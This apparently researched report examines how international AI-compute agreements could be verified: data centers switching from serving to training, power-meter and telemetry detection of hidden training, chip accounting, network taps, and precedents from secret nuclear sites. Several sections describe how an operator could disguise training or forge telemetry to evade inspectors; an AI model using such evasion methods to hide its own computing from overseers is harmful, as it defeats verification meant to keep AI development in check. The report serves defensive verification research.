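The last step is to start the run and fix whatever breaks, which may take the longest on a large cluster. A well-prepared operator could probably do all this in a day or two, but that is a guess because operators rarely publish how quickly they move chips between serving and training. In Memphis, xAI began training 19 days after the first rack arrived, which is a rough upper limit because those 19 days included installing the chips.

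The closest public case is a change of user at the same site. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to give the AI company Anthropic all of Colossus 1's capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts, "within the month", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* gives the same figures and timing. The agreement gives only a planned timeline, and the change went in the opposite direction from the one inspectors worry about, since Colossus 1 was the original cluster for xAI's model Grok and Anthropic wanted it mainly to serve its own model, Claude. Still, if a rival company can move into a whole site in about a month, an operator should be able to change the work on its own chips much faster.

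Some sites would be awkward to switch from serving models to training them. Tom's Hardware suggests that SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 partly because it contains several types of GPU. Every step of an ordinary training run waits for the slowest chip, so faster chips in a mixed cluster sit idle part of the time. This is less of a problem for serving, because each group of chips can answer its own requests. A hall designed only for serving may also lack the fast network that training needs. Neither problem would stop an operator whose site had already trained large models.

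### What stays the same outside

The operator needs no new building, permit or grid connection. The chillers keep removing heat, and the trucks keep arriving with spare parts.

Electricity use might rise a little when a data center switches from serving AI models to training them. In a simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the variable part of the chips' power draw averages about half of its peak during serving and about nine-tenths during training. On those figures, a 150-megawatt block of chips would draw at most 60 megawatts more after the switch, or 6 percent of the capacity of a gigawatt campus. A popular new product could cause the same increase. The serving figure is an assumption, so the real change could be smaller.

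Outsiders often don't know who is using a data center because, as Epoch AI notes, rental arrangements are often secret. Colossus 1 could pass from one AI company to another without any change visible from above, and the public knows about the transfer because the companies announced it.

If an operator secretly took chips away from its customers, they might notice slower answers or tighter usage limits, but these are common anyway. Anthropic's customers were complaining about usage limits in the spring of 2026. Axios reports that the company's revenue and usage had been growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, when it had planned for tenfold. An operator diverting chips could blame demand, and most people would believe it.

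### A frontier run on 15 percent of a campus

A cheater wouldn't need to switch a whole campus. Suppose the operator takes 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds):

**100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the secret run would use about 60 percent as much computing. The run would draw about 150 megawatts at Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or 15 percent of the power of a 1-gigawatt campus. The other 85 percent could still be used to serve customers.

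The calculation is fairly conservative. It uses the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, and the chip is about twice as fast with the 8-bit numbers common in frontier training. Abilene's newer chips would also draw only about 116 megawatts to provide 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Total computing | What it corresponds to | Time at 16-bit speed | Time at 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Strictest proposed ban | 7 hours | 3.5 hours |
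| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 | 145 days | 73 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Loosest proposed ban | 289 days | 146 days |

With switching, outsiders can notice only the training itself, so the length of the run is all the time they have.

### Telling training from serving by power draw

Training makes power draw rise and fall in a regular pattern that a good enough power meter can detect. In each step, a chip runs examples through the model, calculates how the model should change, and then updates it. The update depends on memory speed more than arithmetic, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. A large cluster also has a slower cycle, repeating about once a second, in which its chips all compute at once and then draw less power while they exchange updates. Serving doesn't produce such a regular pattern, because requests start and finish at different times.

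In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognize training from the sensors already built into Nvidia chips. They recorded more than 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU, taking power, temperature and seven other readings once a second. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised jobs when the program had not seen the disguise before. The bigger problem is that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so a government that owns the data center could forge them unless the hardware prevented tampering.

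An inspector can avoid that problem by bringing her own sensor. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, for five seconds at a time. Their program distinguished training, serving and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

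They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They trained the detector on three of the disguises and left the fourth out of training. It caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the brief power dip raised this to at least 98 percent. That last figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers designed the rule after seeing which disguise the detector often missed.

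In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a monitor that learned what permitted work looks like and flagged anything else, rather than learning what training looks like. In a one-day test on one H200, training started and stopped during ordinary serving. The monitor caught all 188 of the hidden episodes he scored, with a median delay of three seconds.

The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains while inspectors make that recording, the monitor may later miss training without any sign of failure. Inspectors can test the monitor by running a known training job, but Kimpson found that this test doesn't expose every failure.

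False alarms are also a problem at scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could put probes on only a small sample of chips, but the operator might see which ones and do the forbidden work on the others.

A single meter for a whole building would be much more practical. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one and used a method from sonar to follow the once-a-second beat as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the recordings without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter that records every 15 minutes would miss the beat.

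One false flag per hundred recordings would still mean about three a day at every site, so the researchers combined the recordings over time. The combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. The most effective of the eight disguises they tried hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but after a day the combined test had caught 87 percent of the disguised runs. In a small experiment, the operator also needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model with this disguise. At that rate, matching Grok 4 on 100,000 chips would take about nine months instead of five.

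These results are promising, but nobody has shown that they hold in a real data center. The power traces came from a mathematical model, and the efficiency experiment used a language model thousands of times smaller than a frontier one. Kimpson and colleagues plan a test on real clusters but don't yet have the equipment.

In the simulation, the hidden run also made up 90 percent of the AI load behind the meter. On a gigawatt campus, a 150-megawatt run would be only 15 percent of the load, and a meter at the main grid connection might not detect it. A meter on each building would be closer to the simulated case. At Abilene, each building draws about 147 megawatts, so a run that size would fill roughly one building.

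An operator could also hide the beat with batteries like xAI's. Inspectors could then put the meter between the batteries and the chips, but that requires more access. Some permitted work, such as answering a huge batch of stored requests, has a similar beat, so an alarm would justify questions rather than an accusation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2024 that recognizing a data center's work from its power use would likely be difficult if a determined state were hiding it, though more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The 2026 experiments are somewhat more encouraging. But small research teams designed the disguises used in them, and a state could spend years on better ones.

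*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and serving may become harder to tell apart as their computations grow more alike. Part of modern training already consists of having a model write many answers and rewarding the good ones, and writing those answers is much the same work as serving.

### Sites that keep running and sites that shut down

How much outsiders can learn depends heavily on whether the agreement lets data centers keep running. If it does, the detection window is about zero, so net warning is negative from the start, and the forbidden work continues while outsiders notice and confirm it. They might learn of it only when someone talks or the new model appears.

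If the agreement requires a data center to shut down, outsiders only have to notice that its computers are on, and no longer have to work out what kind of computing they are doing. A campus that should be drawing almost no power suddenly needs 150 megawatts, and its chillers become warm. The utility would see the increase in demand within minutes, though it might be helping the cheater.

Foreign governments without access to the meter could use thermal satellites. If a satellite passed weekly and clouds spoiled half its images, the first usable image would arrive on average about ten days after the restart, and a second one to confirm it about two weeks later. In those three and a half weeks, 100,000 chips at 16-bit speed would do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 8 percent of the loosest proposed limit, so other governments would have almost nine months left to respond, or four months if the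 chips ran at 8-bit speed. The cheater would, however, have reached the strictest limit on the first day.

Warning could come slightly earlier if the site had been idle for a long time. Staff would have to return, test the cooling and replace failed parts, and outsiders might notice their cars. This warning would be unreliable, though, because the owner could describe the activity as maintenance.

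A small restart would be much harder to see. An idle campus might use 120 kilowatts for lights, pumps and drying the air, and a cluster drawing that much can pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Shutting down only part of a campus is also risky, because analysts can check that a whole building has gone cold but not that a row of racks is idle when the row beside it is busy.

China's hidden bitcoin miners show that ordering a shutdown doesn't guarantee one. A more serious drawback is that a shutdown would deprive people of AI services they use every day. Scher and colleagues want to keep current AI applications available, so their draft agreement would let many data centers keep running. Even under this proposal, which is one of the strictest, inspectors would have to deal with data centers changing their work.

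### Counting chips and their working hours

The pessimistic case assumes that inspectors stay outside the fence. Three of the main verification proposals would let them, or at least their instruments, inside: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

All three involve chip accounting. In the simplest version, inspectors visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that these inspections could begin immediately, while most other methods need years of research. It also argues that tracking chips is better than searching for buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow and many small sites can train one model together. Inspectors would need another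 way to find chips missed by the count.

Counting chips does not by itself warn inspectors that a data center has changed its work, because the same chips are in the same racks before and after. But inspectors can use the count to work out how much computing the operator has to explain. The operator could then keep a register of what every chip did, and inspectors could check whether the unexplained time is enough for a violation.

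The precision they need depends on the compute limit. A gigawatt campus that uses 1.5 kilowatts per chip has about 670,000 H100s, which provide 1.4 billion chip-hours in 90 days. The secret run described above would use 216 million of those chip-hours, or 15 percent, so a register that left 5 percent of chip-hours unexplained would rule it out. Passing 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, one two-thousandth of the total, and no realistic register would be accurate enough to rule that out.

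Checking the register is difficult too. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and see whether they get the same results, but the operator won't want foreigners to see its models. Inspectors would therefore need a separate cluster that both sides trust, and building one is an unsolved problem. Electricity readings can't replace the register. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found, from measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips, that these readings limit hidden computing only weakly.

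### Meters and network taps

On-site meters would help more directly, since they could cut the time to notice from months to minutes or hours, but they still wouldn't give warning before the training starts. In the simulation, the combined test caught 44 percent of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 75 percent within six hours, while 100,000 H100s need seven hours to pass the strictest limit. Inspectors already at the site might have barely enough time to look. If they had to negotiate a visit first, they would be too late under that limit but could still have months under the loosest one.

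As of late 2026, the meters have been tested only on single chips in the laboratory and in simulations of whole sites. The probes are ordinary commercial equipment, so a trial in a working data center could probably start soon if an operator agreed. Reliable use against a hostile government is much further off.

A *network tap* copies or records the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues suggest placing taps between chips and comparing the traffic with the work the operator declared. Some versions could go into existing data centers, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

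Cankaya and colleagues propose taps on every cable that connects the data center to the outside world. The taps would turn all the traffic into *hashes*, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but could later demand some of the original data. That data would go to a secure facility for checking, and the hashes would reveal any substitution. Inspectors could thus audit the operator without reading all its customers' messages.

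These outer taps wouldn't stop secret training, but they would make it harder to take the finished model away. If every cable has a tap and guards search everyone who leaves, the model may be stuck in the building while inspectors investigate. The searches matter because a large model could fit on a drive the size of a paperback.

No such tap exists yet. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

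Another option is to limit the network so that the chips can serve customers but can't easily train together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can be enough for serving customers because text takes up little space. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, which is a guess, the group would need to send only about half a megabyte per second.

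With heavy compression, groups of chips might train a model like Llama 3.1 together over links of about 13 megabytes per second, so the bandwidth limit would have to be well below that. But commercial services usually send each token in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, according to Cankaya and colleagues, which would bring the group's ordinary traffic to about 26 megabytes per second. To stay under the limit, the operator would have to add the wrappers outside the restricted link.

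Even so, this may be the most useful technical measure for gaining time. An operator that wanted to train a large model at full speed would first have to rewire thousands of chips, probably in front of cameras. The rewiring would take days or weeks, and inspectors could notice it before the training began. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, small changes to existing technology would be enough, though inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the limits.

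### Bringing the chips together

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put every cluster above its 16-chip limit in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant technology might later allow fewer visits. Scher and colleagues also want to phase in the agreement.

Bringing the chips together in fewer buildings requires political will and a lot of moving, but little new technology. Inspectors would have less to watch and could afford permanent teams, which could investigate an alarm in hours instead of weeks.

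Staff at the sites could also provide warning. A secret run on 100,000 chips would be hard to organize without the engineers noticing, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews among the measures closest to ready. These may not work, because a government might choose loyal staff or frighten the others into silence.

By contrast, they expect that a capable government could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. They wrote that in July 2025, and experiments since then have narrowed the gap only a little. In May 2026, the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss power sensors, repeated computations and similar methods. That is a good sign for a young field, but governments could not install a complete system today.

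A government could still expel the inspectors, cut the cables to their instruments and start training openly. Everyone would know within hours, so almost all the remaining time would be the time the forbidden work takes. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, training would take five to ten months under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and less than a working day under a limit of 10²⁴, unless the operator first had to rewire the chips.

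## How long did secret nuclear sites stay hidden?

No government is known to have hidden an AI cluster from inspectors, so the best evidence on how long one could stay secret comes from nuclear programs. The best-documented new nuclear sites stayed hidden from the public for two to seven years, although foreign governments suspected some of them much earlier. At Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, analysts publicly identified a new reactor about three months after work began but missed the conversion of an old building nearby for 19 months.

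Natanz and Fordow are Iranian plants that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges until it can be used in reactor fuel or, with more spinning, in a bomb. Al-Kibar was a Syrian reactor.

| Site | Work began | Foreign governments knew | Public knew (delay) | First clue | How near to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 2000 | Suspected from about late 2001 | August 2002 (about 2 years) | Spy satellites and purchasing records | Pilot plant nearly complete by February 2003 |
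| Fordow | Tunnels in 2002, renewed work in 2006 or 2007 | Before September 2009 | September 2009 (2 to 3 years from renewed work) | Undisclosed intelligence | At least 15 months away |
| Al-Kibar | Mid-2001 | Found the building in 2005–06, identified it in spring 2007 | April 2008 (almost 7 years) | Contacts between North Koreans and Syrians | Weeks to months away when Israel bombed it |
| Yongbyon centrifuge hall (conversion) | April 2009 | Unclear | November 2010 (19 months) | North Korea showed it to visitors | Already running, according to North Korea |
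| Yongbyon reactor | July 2010 | Unclear | November 2010 (3 months) | Satellite images | Years away |
| Yongbyon suspected enrichment building | By December 2024 | Unclear | June 2025 (6 months) | Satellite images | Exterior complete |
| Hami missile silos, China | March 2021 | Unclear | July 2021 (under 5 months) | Satellite images | Early construction |

### Natanz and Fordow

The public learned of Natanz on August 14, 2002, when an Iranian exile group held a press conference in Washington. The group named two "top secret" sites and accused Iran of using front companies to buy equipment (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*).

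American intelligence agencies were ahead of the exiles, who had identified the right place but were wrong about its purpose. The journalist Mark Hibbs reported in December 2002 that the agencies had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year and had given the IAEA its coordinates in mid-2002, according to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2007). According to Hibbs's article, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2006), the agencies relied partly on high-resolution satellite images and partly on information about Iran's purchases.

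Private analysts could buy satellite images too, but they didn't know where to look. ISIS, a Washington institute that studies nuclear programs, found Natanz on commercial images only after the exiles had revealed the site.

Inspectors didn't get in for another six months. They had planned to visit in October 2002, but Iran put them off until February 21, 2003. By then the pilot plant was nearly complete and a much larger plant was under construction, according to the IAEA (2003). Arms Control Today reports that the inspectors saw about 164 centrifuges. The large plant didn't start operating until February 2007, partly because Iran had agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment. As with the first building at Abilene, part of the site was almost ready years before the rest.

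Fordow is harder to date because it is inside a mountain. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) cites commercial images that show construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. ISIS's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* includes an image from June 10, 2006, that shows no renewed work yet. Iran claimed that it had prepared the tunnels as an emergency shelter for various organizations and had started work on the enrichment plant only in the second half of 2007.

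In *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran*, Brannan studied images from 2004 and 2005 and concluded that the site had begun as an ordinary military tunnel. He said in Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) that Iran had hundreds of those. But documents that Israel seized in 2018 show that Iran was building an enrichment plant there as early as 2002, according to FDD (2019), a think tank that is very critical of Iran's government. If so, Brannan misjudged the site's purpose even though he already knew its location.

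Iran told the IAEA about Fordow on September 21, 2009, and the United States, Britain and France announced it publicly four days later (Iran Watch, *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, 2009). A senior US official said Iran disclosed the site only because it knew American intelligence had found it, though an article in Common Dreams (2009) disputes that Washington knew Iran's reasons. Several governments gave the IAEA detailed information about the plant's design, which matched what inspectors found. Satellites can't see inside a mountain, so the design information probably came from people, documents or intercepted messages.

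Inspectors reached Fordow on October 26, five weeks after Iran's letter. They found pipes and cables in place for about 3,000 centrifuges, but no centrifuges. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011, so other governments had at least 15 months to respond.

Iran also argued that it had broken no rule. The IAEA held that Iran had to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one, but in 2007 Iran had gone back to an older rule that required details only six months before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement would need to avoid the same loophole. If a government had to declare a data center only shortly before the chips went in, it could legally finish the building in secret.

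### Al-Kibar

Syria began building its reactor between April 26 and August 4, 2001, according to the IAEA's (2008) analysis of satellite images. Foreign intelligence agencies took almost six years to identify it.

In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), unnamed American officials said they had information that North Korean nuclear specialists were meeting senior Syrians, and had judged by 2003 that the meetings were probably about nuclear work. In 2005 they learned of a joint project under way somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region. Analysts then searched images of the area and found a large, unexplained building near the Euphrates.

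The exterior was already complete and revealed very little. Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to hide the building's resemblance to a reactor at Yongbyon. It had put the site in a canyon and connected the cooling system to the river through pipes and an underground tank. Analysts could see no large power supply, ventilation or cooling system.

The Americans used dozens of handheld photographs, taken inside and outside the building and obtained in spring 2007, to confirm that it held a reactor. They authenticated the photographs partly by checking that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched the satellite images. They had found the building with satellite images, but those images had not revealed the reactor.

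Visible construction finished in early August 2007, after which the reactor needed only weeks or months of testing. The Americans became sure with three to five months left in a detection window of about six years. That gave Israel enough time to bomb the reactor on September 6, before Syria had loaded any fuel. The public heard the American account the following April.

If analysts took as long to notice a data center as they took with al-Kibar, one built at Abilene's speed would have been running for about three years by then. They would probably be faster now, because satellites photograph the world much more often. When the Americans searched their archive, they found only one good image of al-Kibar. But frequent images aren't enough on their own. The IAEA (2011) used commercial images of al-Kibar from 2001 to 2007, so pictures existed throughout its construction, yet no outside analyst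 is known to have identified it from them.

International confirmation took much longer. Syria demolished the remains and denied that the building had been a reactor. In 2011, the IAEA called it "very likely" a reactor. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the cooling system was consistent with a reactor only after workers had dug it up. That was 18 years after the American briefing, and it required a new Syrian government. Countries that want to act together on evidence of a secret data center shouldn't assume that confirmation will take weeks.

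### The blue roof at Yongbyon

On November 12, 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues to a building in Yongbyon's fuel fabrication plant. Hecker expected to see at most a few small groups of centrifuges. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes two long halls full of them, which he saw from an observation deck. His hosts said there were 2,000.

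Hecker had visited this building in February 2008, when it was a disabled workshop for making metal fuel rods. It looked so different in 2010 that he took it for a new building and recognized it only later. Other specialists knew it as an empty shell. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010) shows an earlier photograph of a machine shop with the lathes gone.

The North Koreans told Hecker that they started the conversion in April 2009, the month they expelled international inspectors, and finished it a few days before his visit. *North Korea from 30,000 feet* (Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin, 2012) reviews satellite images to see what outsiders could have noticed. On June 3, 2009, the building looked the same as it had when the inspectors left. Workers later gutted it, installed heating and air conditioning, and put on a bright blue metal roof about 120 meters long. They also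 built or refitted several other buildings nearby.

The work was visible from above, but a new roof on an old factory is easy to explain. Hecker wrote that the plant had gone "undetected" in the middle of the site. American intelligence agencies may have known more than he did, but he was well placed to judge what outside experts knew. The plant was also much larger than he and most other analysts had thought North Korea could build.

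North Korea had even announced its enrichment work. In April 2009 it said it would make its own fuel for a new type of reactor, and in September it claimed success in experimental enrichment. One official reminded Hecker that nobody had believed North Korea. Outsiders had both the declaration and the images but didn't connect them.

The new reactor is a useful comparison because North Korea was building it in the same complex in the same year. The chief engineer told Hecker that work had started on July 31, 2010. Satellite images showed construction from late September, and the first public image appeared on November 4, when the walls were about a meter high. In early 2012, Milonopoulos and colleagues thought the reactor would take at least two more years to finish.

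This comparison is the closest thing in the nuclear record to a controlled test of new builds against conversions, and it strongly suggests that new builds are easier to detect. The test is imperfect because North Korea showed the reactor to visitors while it was still a hole in the ground. Analysts also had a particular reason to watch the site, since the country had blown up a well-known cooling tower there in 2008.

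### Finds within six months

Open-source researchers have recently found new construction much faster than they found al-Kibar. On July 26, 2021, the Federation of American Scientists reported a field of missile silos near Hami in western China, less than five months after work began there in March. Its analysts knew what to look for because researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California had reported a similar field near Yumen a few weeks earlier, where work had started in 2020. At both sites, China covered the silos with identical domes, spaced in a regular grid across the desert, a pattern not seen in ordinary building projects.

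A more recent example is a new building at Yongbyon. According to 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), an image from December 9, 2024, showed rows of holes for the building's pillars. The frame was up by March 30 and the exterior was complete by May 26. By the time 38 North published its analysis in June, the IAEA had also suggested that the building was for enrichment.

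Analysts recognized it largely by its shape. The building measures 120 by 47 meters, nearly the same as a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, and has a similar large central hall with offices along the sides. It doesn't look much like the centrifuge hall Hecker saw, which had to fit inside an old fuel workshop. Builders who start from nothing tend to choose a layout that suits the work and may reuse it at another site, while a converted building keeps its old shape.

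These finds took three to six months, which would leave plenty of time if the site were a new data center like Abilene but would be too long for a conversion as fast as Colossus. The analysts also had an easier task than searching a whole country for one unfamiliar building, because they either had been watching the place for decades or were looking for a pattern they had just seen elsewhere.

### How data centers differ from nuclear sites

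A large AI cluster needs far more electricity than a centrifuge plant. North Korea said its 2,000 centrifuges had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year. If each unit takes 200 kilowatt-hours, a generous guess, the centrifuges draw about 180 kilowatts on average. The Colossus AI cluster drew over 1,600 times as much in 2025. A utility or a satellite analyst is therefore much more likely to notice a cluster of that size than a centrifuge hall.

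The advantage disappears for small clusters, because a cluster using no more power than those centrifuges could still exceed the strictest draft limit within a year.

A large data center usually has rows of chillers outside, whereas Syria hid its reactor's cooling system underground and released the heat into a river. A data center near a river could try the same, although pipes and pumps big enough for hundreds of megawatts would be harder to conceal.

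Secret nuclear sites also attract attention because of where they are. Al-Kibar was a big, unexplained building in remote desert. Iran was burying large halls at Natanz, and a State Department spokesman treated that as evidence of bad intentions, according to the Acronym Institute. A data center can sit in a business park beside a dozen similar buildings, with thousands more under way around the world. It would resemble Fordow before 2009, when that site was one tunnel among hundreds. But a cheater who feared an air strike might bury the cluster anyway and give up this camouflage.

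A secret data center also needs more ordinary people and parts than a secret reactor. Only North Korea had built a reactor of al-Kibar's type in the previous 35 years, so its specialists' trips to Syria were a strong clue. Hundreds of companies employ engineers who can build data centers, and an order for 10,000 AI chips isn't unusual. But with chip accounting, an order that nobody could explain would be as suspicious as a shipment of centrifuge parts.

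How quickly a site can be built or converted probably matters most. North Korea took 19 months to convert its building, while xAI claims it finished Colossus in 122 days. American agencies began to suspect Natanz a year or two after construction started. The same delay would leave a few months of warning at best for a new data center and none for a conversion.

### Sites that nobody found

The known cases are also a biased sample, because sites that stayed secret aren't in the table. For example, on July 17, 2026, Syria's new government told the IAEA about another site left over from the old regime. Inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). Zappei reports that 55 tonnes of it were fuel rods, and that the old regime had never declared the plant that made them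 either.

The reactor had been publicly known for 18 years by then, and the IAEA had spent much of that time investigating it. Its inspectors still didn't find the fuel until Syria told them where it was. Some governments may have known the location sooner. Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) suggests that it may be a place called Site 99, whose entrances Israeli officials say they bombed in late 2024.

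North Korea probably had a hidden plant as well. Milonopoulos and colleagues point out that the country claimed success in enrichment in September 2009, before the building with the blue roof could have been ready, and conclude that there must have been a smaller centrifuge plant somewhere else. In 2010 Hecker worried that another plant, at least as large as the hall he had seen, was making material for bombs.

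If the Syrian fuel was hidden from the time the reactor was bombed in 2007, it stayed hidden from the IAEA for about 19 years. The public delays for Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar average around four years, and including the fuel store would roughly double that average. Sites that are still secret would raise it further, but nobody knows how many there are.

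## What are the odds of finding a secret project in time?

Competent inspectors would probably find a slow new build before it opened and miss a fast conversion. They can't detect switching before it happens. More precise odds are hard to give. The nuclear record doesn't provide them, because nobody knows how many nuclear sites are still secret. Researchers have instead estimated how many AI chips a government could hide and how many chips smugglers have already moved.

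### Half a million hidden chips

The most detailed public estimate is in *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario of July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, and one branch follows a Chinese project that violates the agreement.

AI Futures Project assumes that this secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is only 0.25 percent of the total, but enough to fill four of Abilene's buildings. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would pass 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold in the loosest proposed ban, in 58 days.

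The estimate depends mostly on tracing chips rather than spotting buildings. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow most chips through customer records. Most of the chips are also in data centers too big to hide. AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. Alexander contributed some of the scenario's text, so he isn't an independent judge.

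The missing 1.5 percent would be 3 million H100-equivalents in 2029, six times the 500,000 that the secret project has in the scenario. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. By that estimate, 500,000 is a fairly modest success for a cheater, and 3 million is slightly above the top of the range.

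That range includes only what China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. American officials would presumably become suspicious much earlier but might not be able to convince anyone else.

AI Futures Project thinks a project this large would very likely be found eventually, and expects to be very confident by 2040 that none exists. Much of that extra confidence depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, including reliable lie detectors. One of the scenario's authors thinks such lie detectors are about two-thirds likely in the world it describes.

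These judgments are about finding a project at some point over a decade, which is much easier than finding a building before it opens. AI Futures Project can accept a late discovery because, Alexander reports, it estimates that a cheater with 1.5 percent of the world's computing would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage over other countries. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.

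### Objections to the estimate

AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would need ten years or more to finish, although the scenario's pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. When a reader questioned this estimate, AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on computing power. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, which is 200 times what the secret project has. If progress were proportional to computing power, a year's work would take the secret project 200 years, so the actual estimate is already much more pessimistic than that.

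This answer is convincing only as long as AI progress needs enormous numbers of chips. Under the plan, companies would publish their AI research, and a secret project could use it. AI Futures Project therefore wants regulators to slow the discovery of better algorithms and let AI improve mainly through more computing power, which a secret project can't get from a paper. Even under that policy, a single paper describing a much better algorithm could save a secret project years of work.

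Another reader wanted to go further and destroy the factories that make advanced chips, along with many of the chips themselves. He thought spies would have an over 70 percent chance of uncovering a secret project in such a world, and he doubted that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would cheat. A third reader answered that each government could still gain power by having slightly better AI than its rival. That seems right, because a government can fear superintelligence and still want to be a little ahead.

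AI Futures Project had a different worry about this proposal. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would matter little if everyone else had hundreds of millions, but it might matter a great deal after everyone else had shut down. A stricter agreement can therefore make the same secret cluster more dangerous and give inspectors less time to find it.

Critics also doubt that anyone could be sure enough that the other side was cheating to act. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, each side could respond to cheating by destroying the other's AI chips, much as nuclear powers deter each other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that nuclear powers have radar to detect incoming missiles, while the equivalent for AI might be a panel of experts who disagree about whether anything dangerous is happening.

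A chip count or an inspection could provide clearer evidence than an expert panel, but governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. That year's treaty left out underground tests.

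Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, expects an AI disaster to push Trump and Xi into negotiating a halt. But he told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the United States doesn't currently have the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped.

### 660,000 smuggled chips

Chip smuggling provides the closest thing to real data on how well outsiders track AI hardware. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions for years.

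Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that diversion and resale brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median estimate would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

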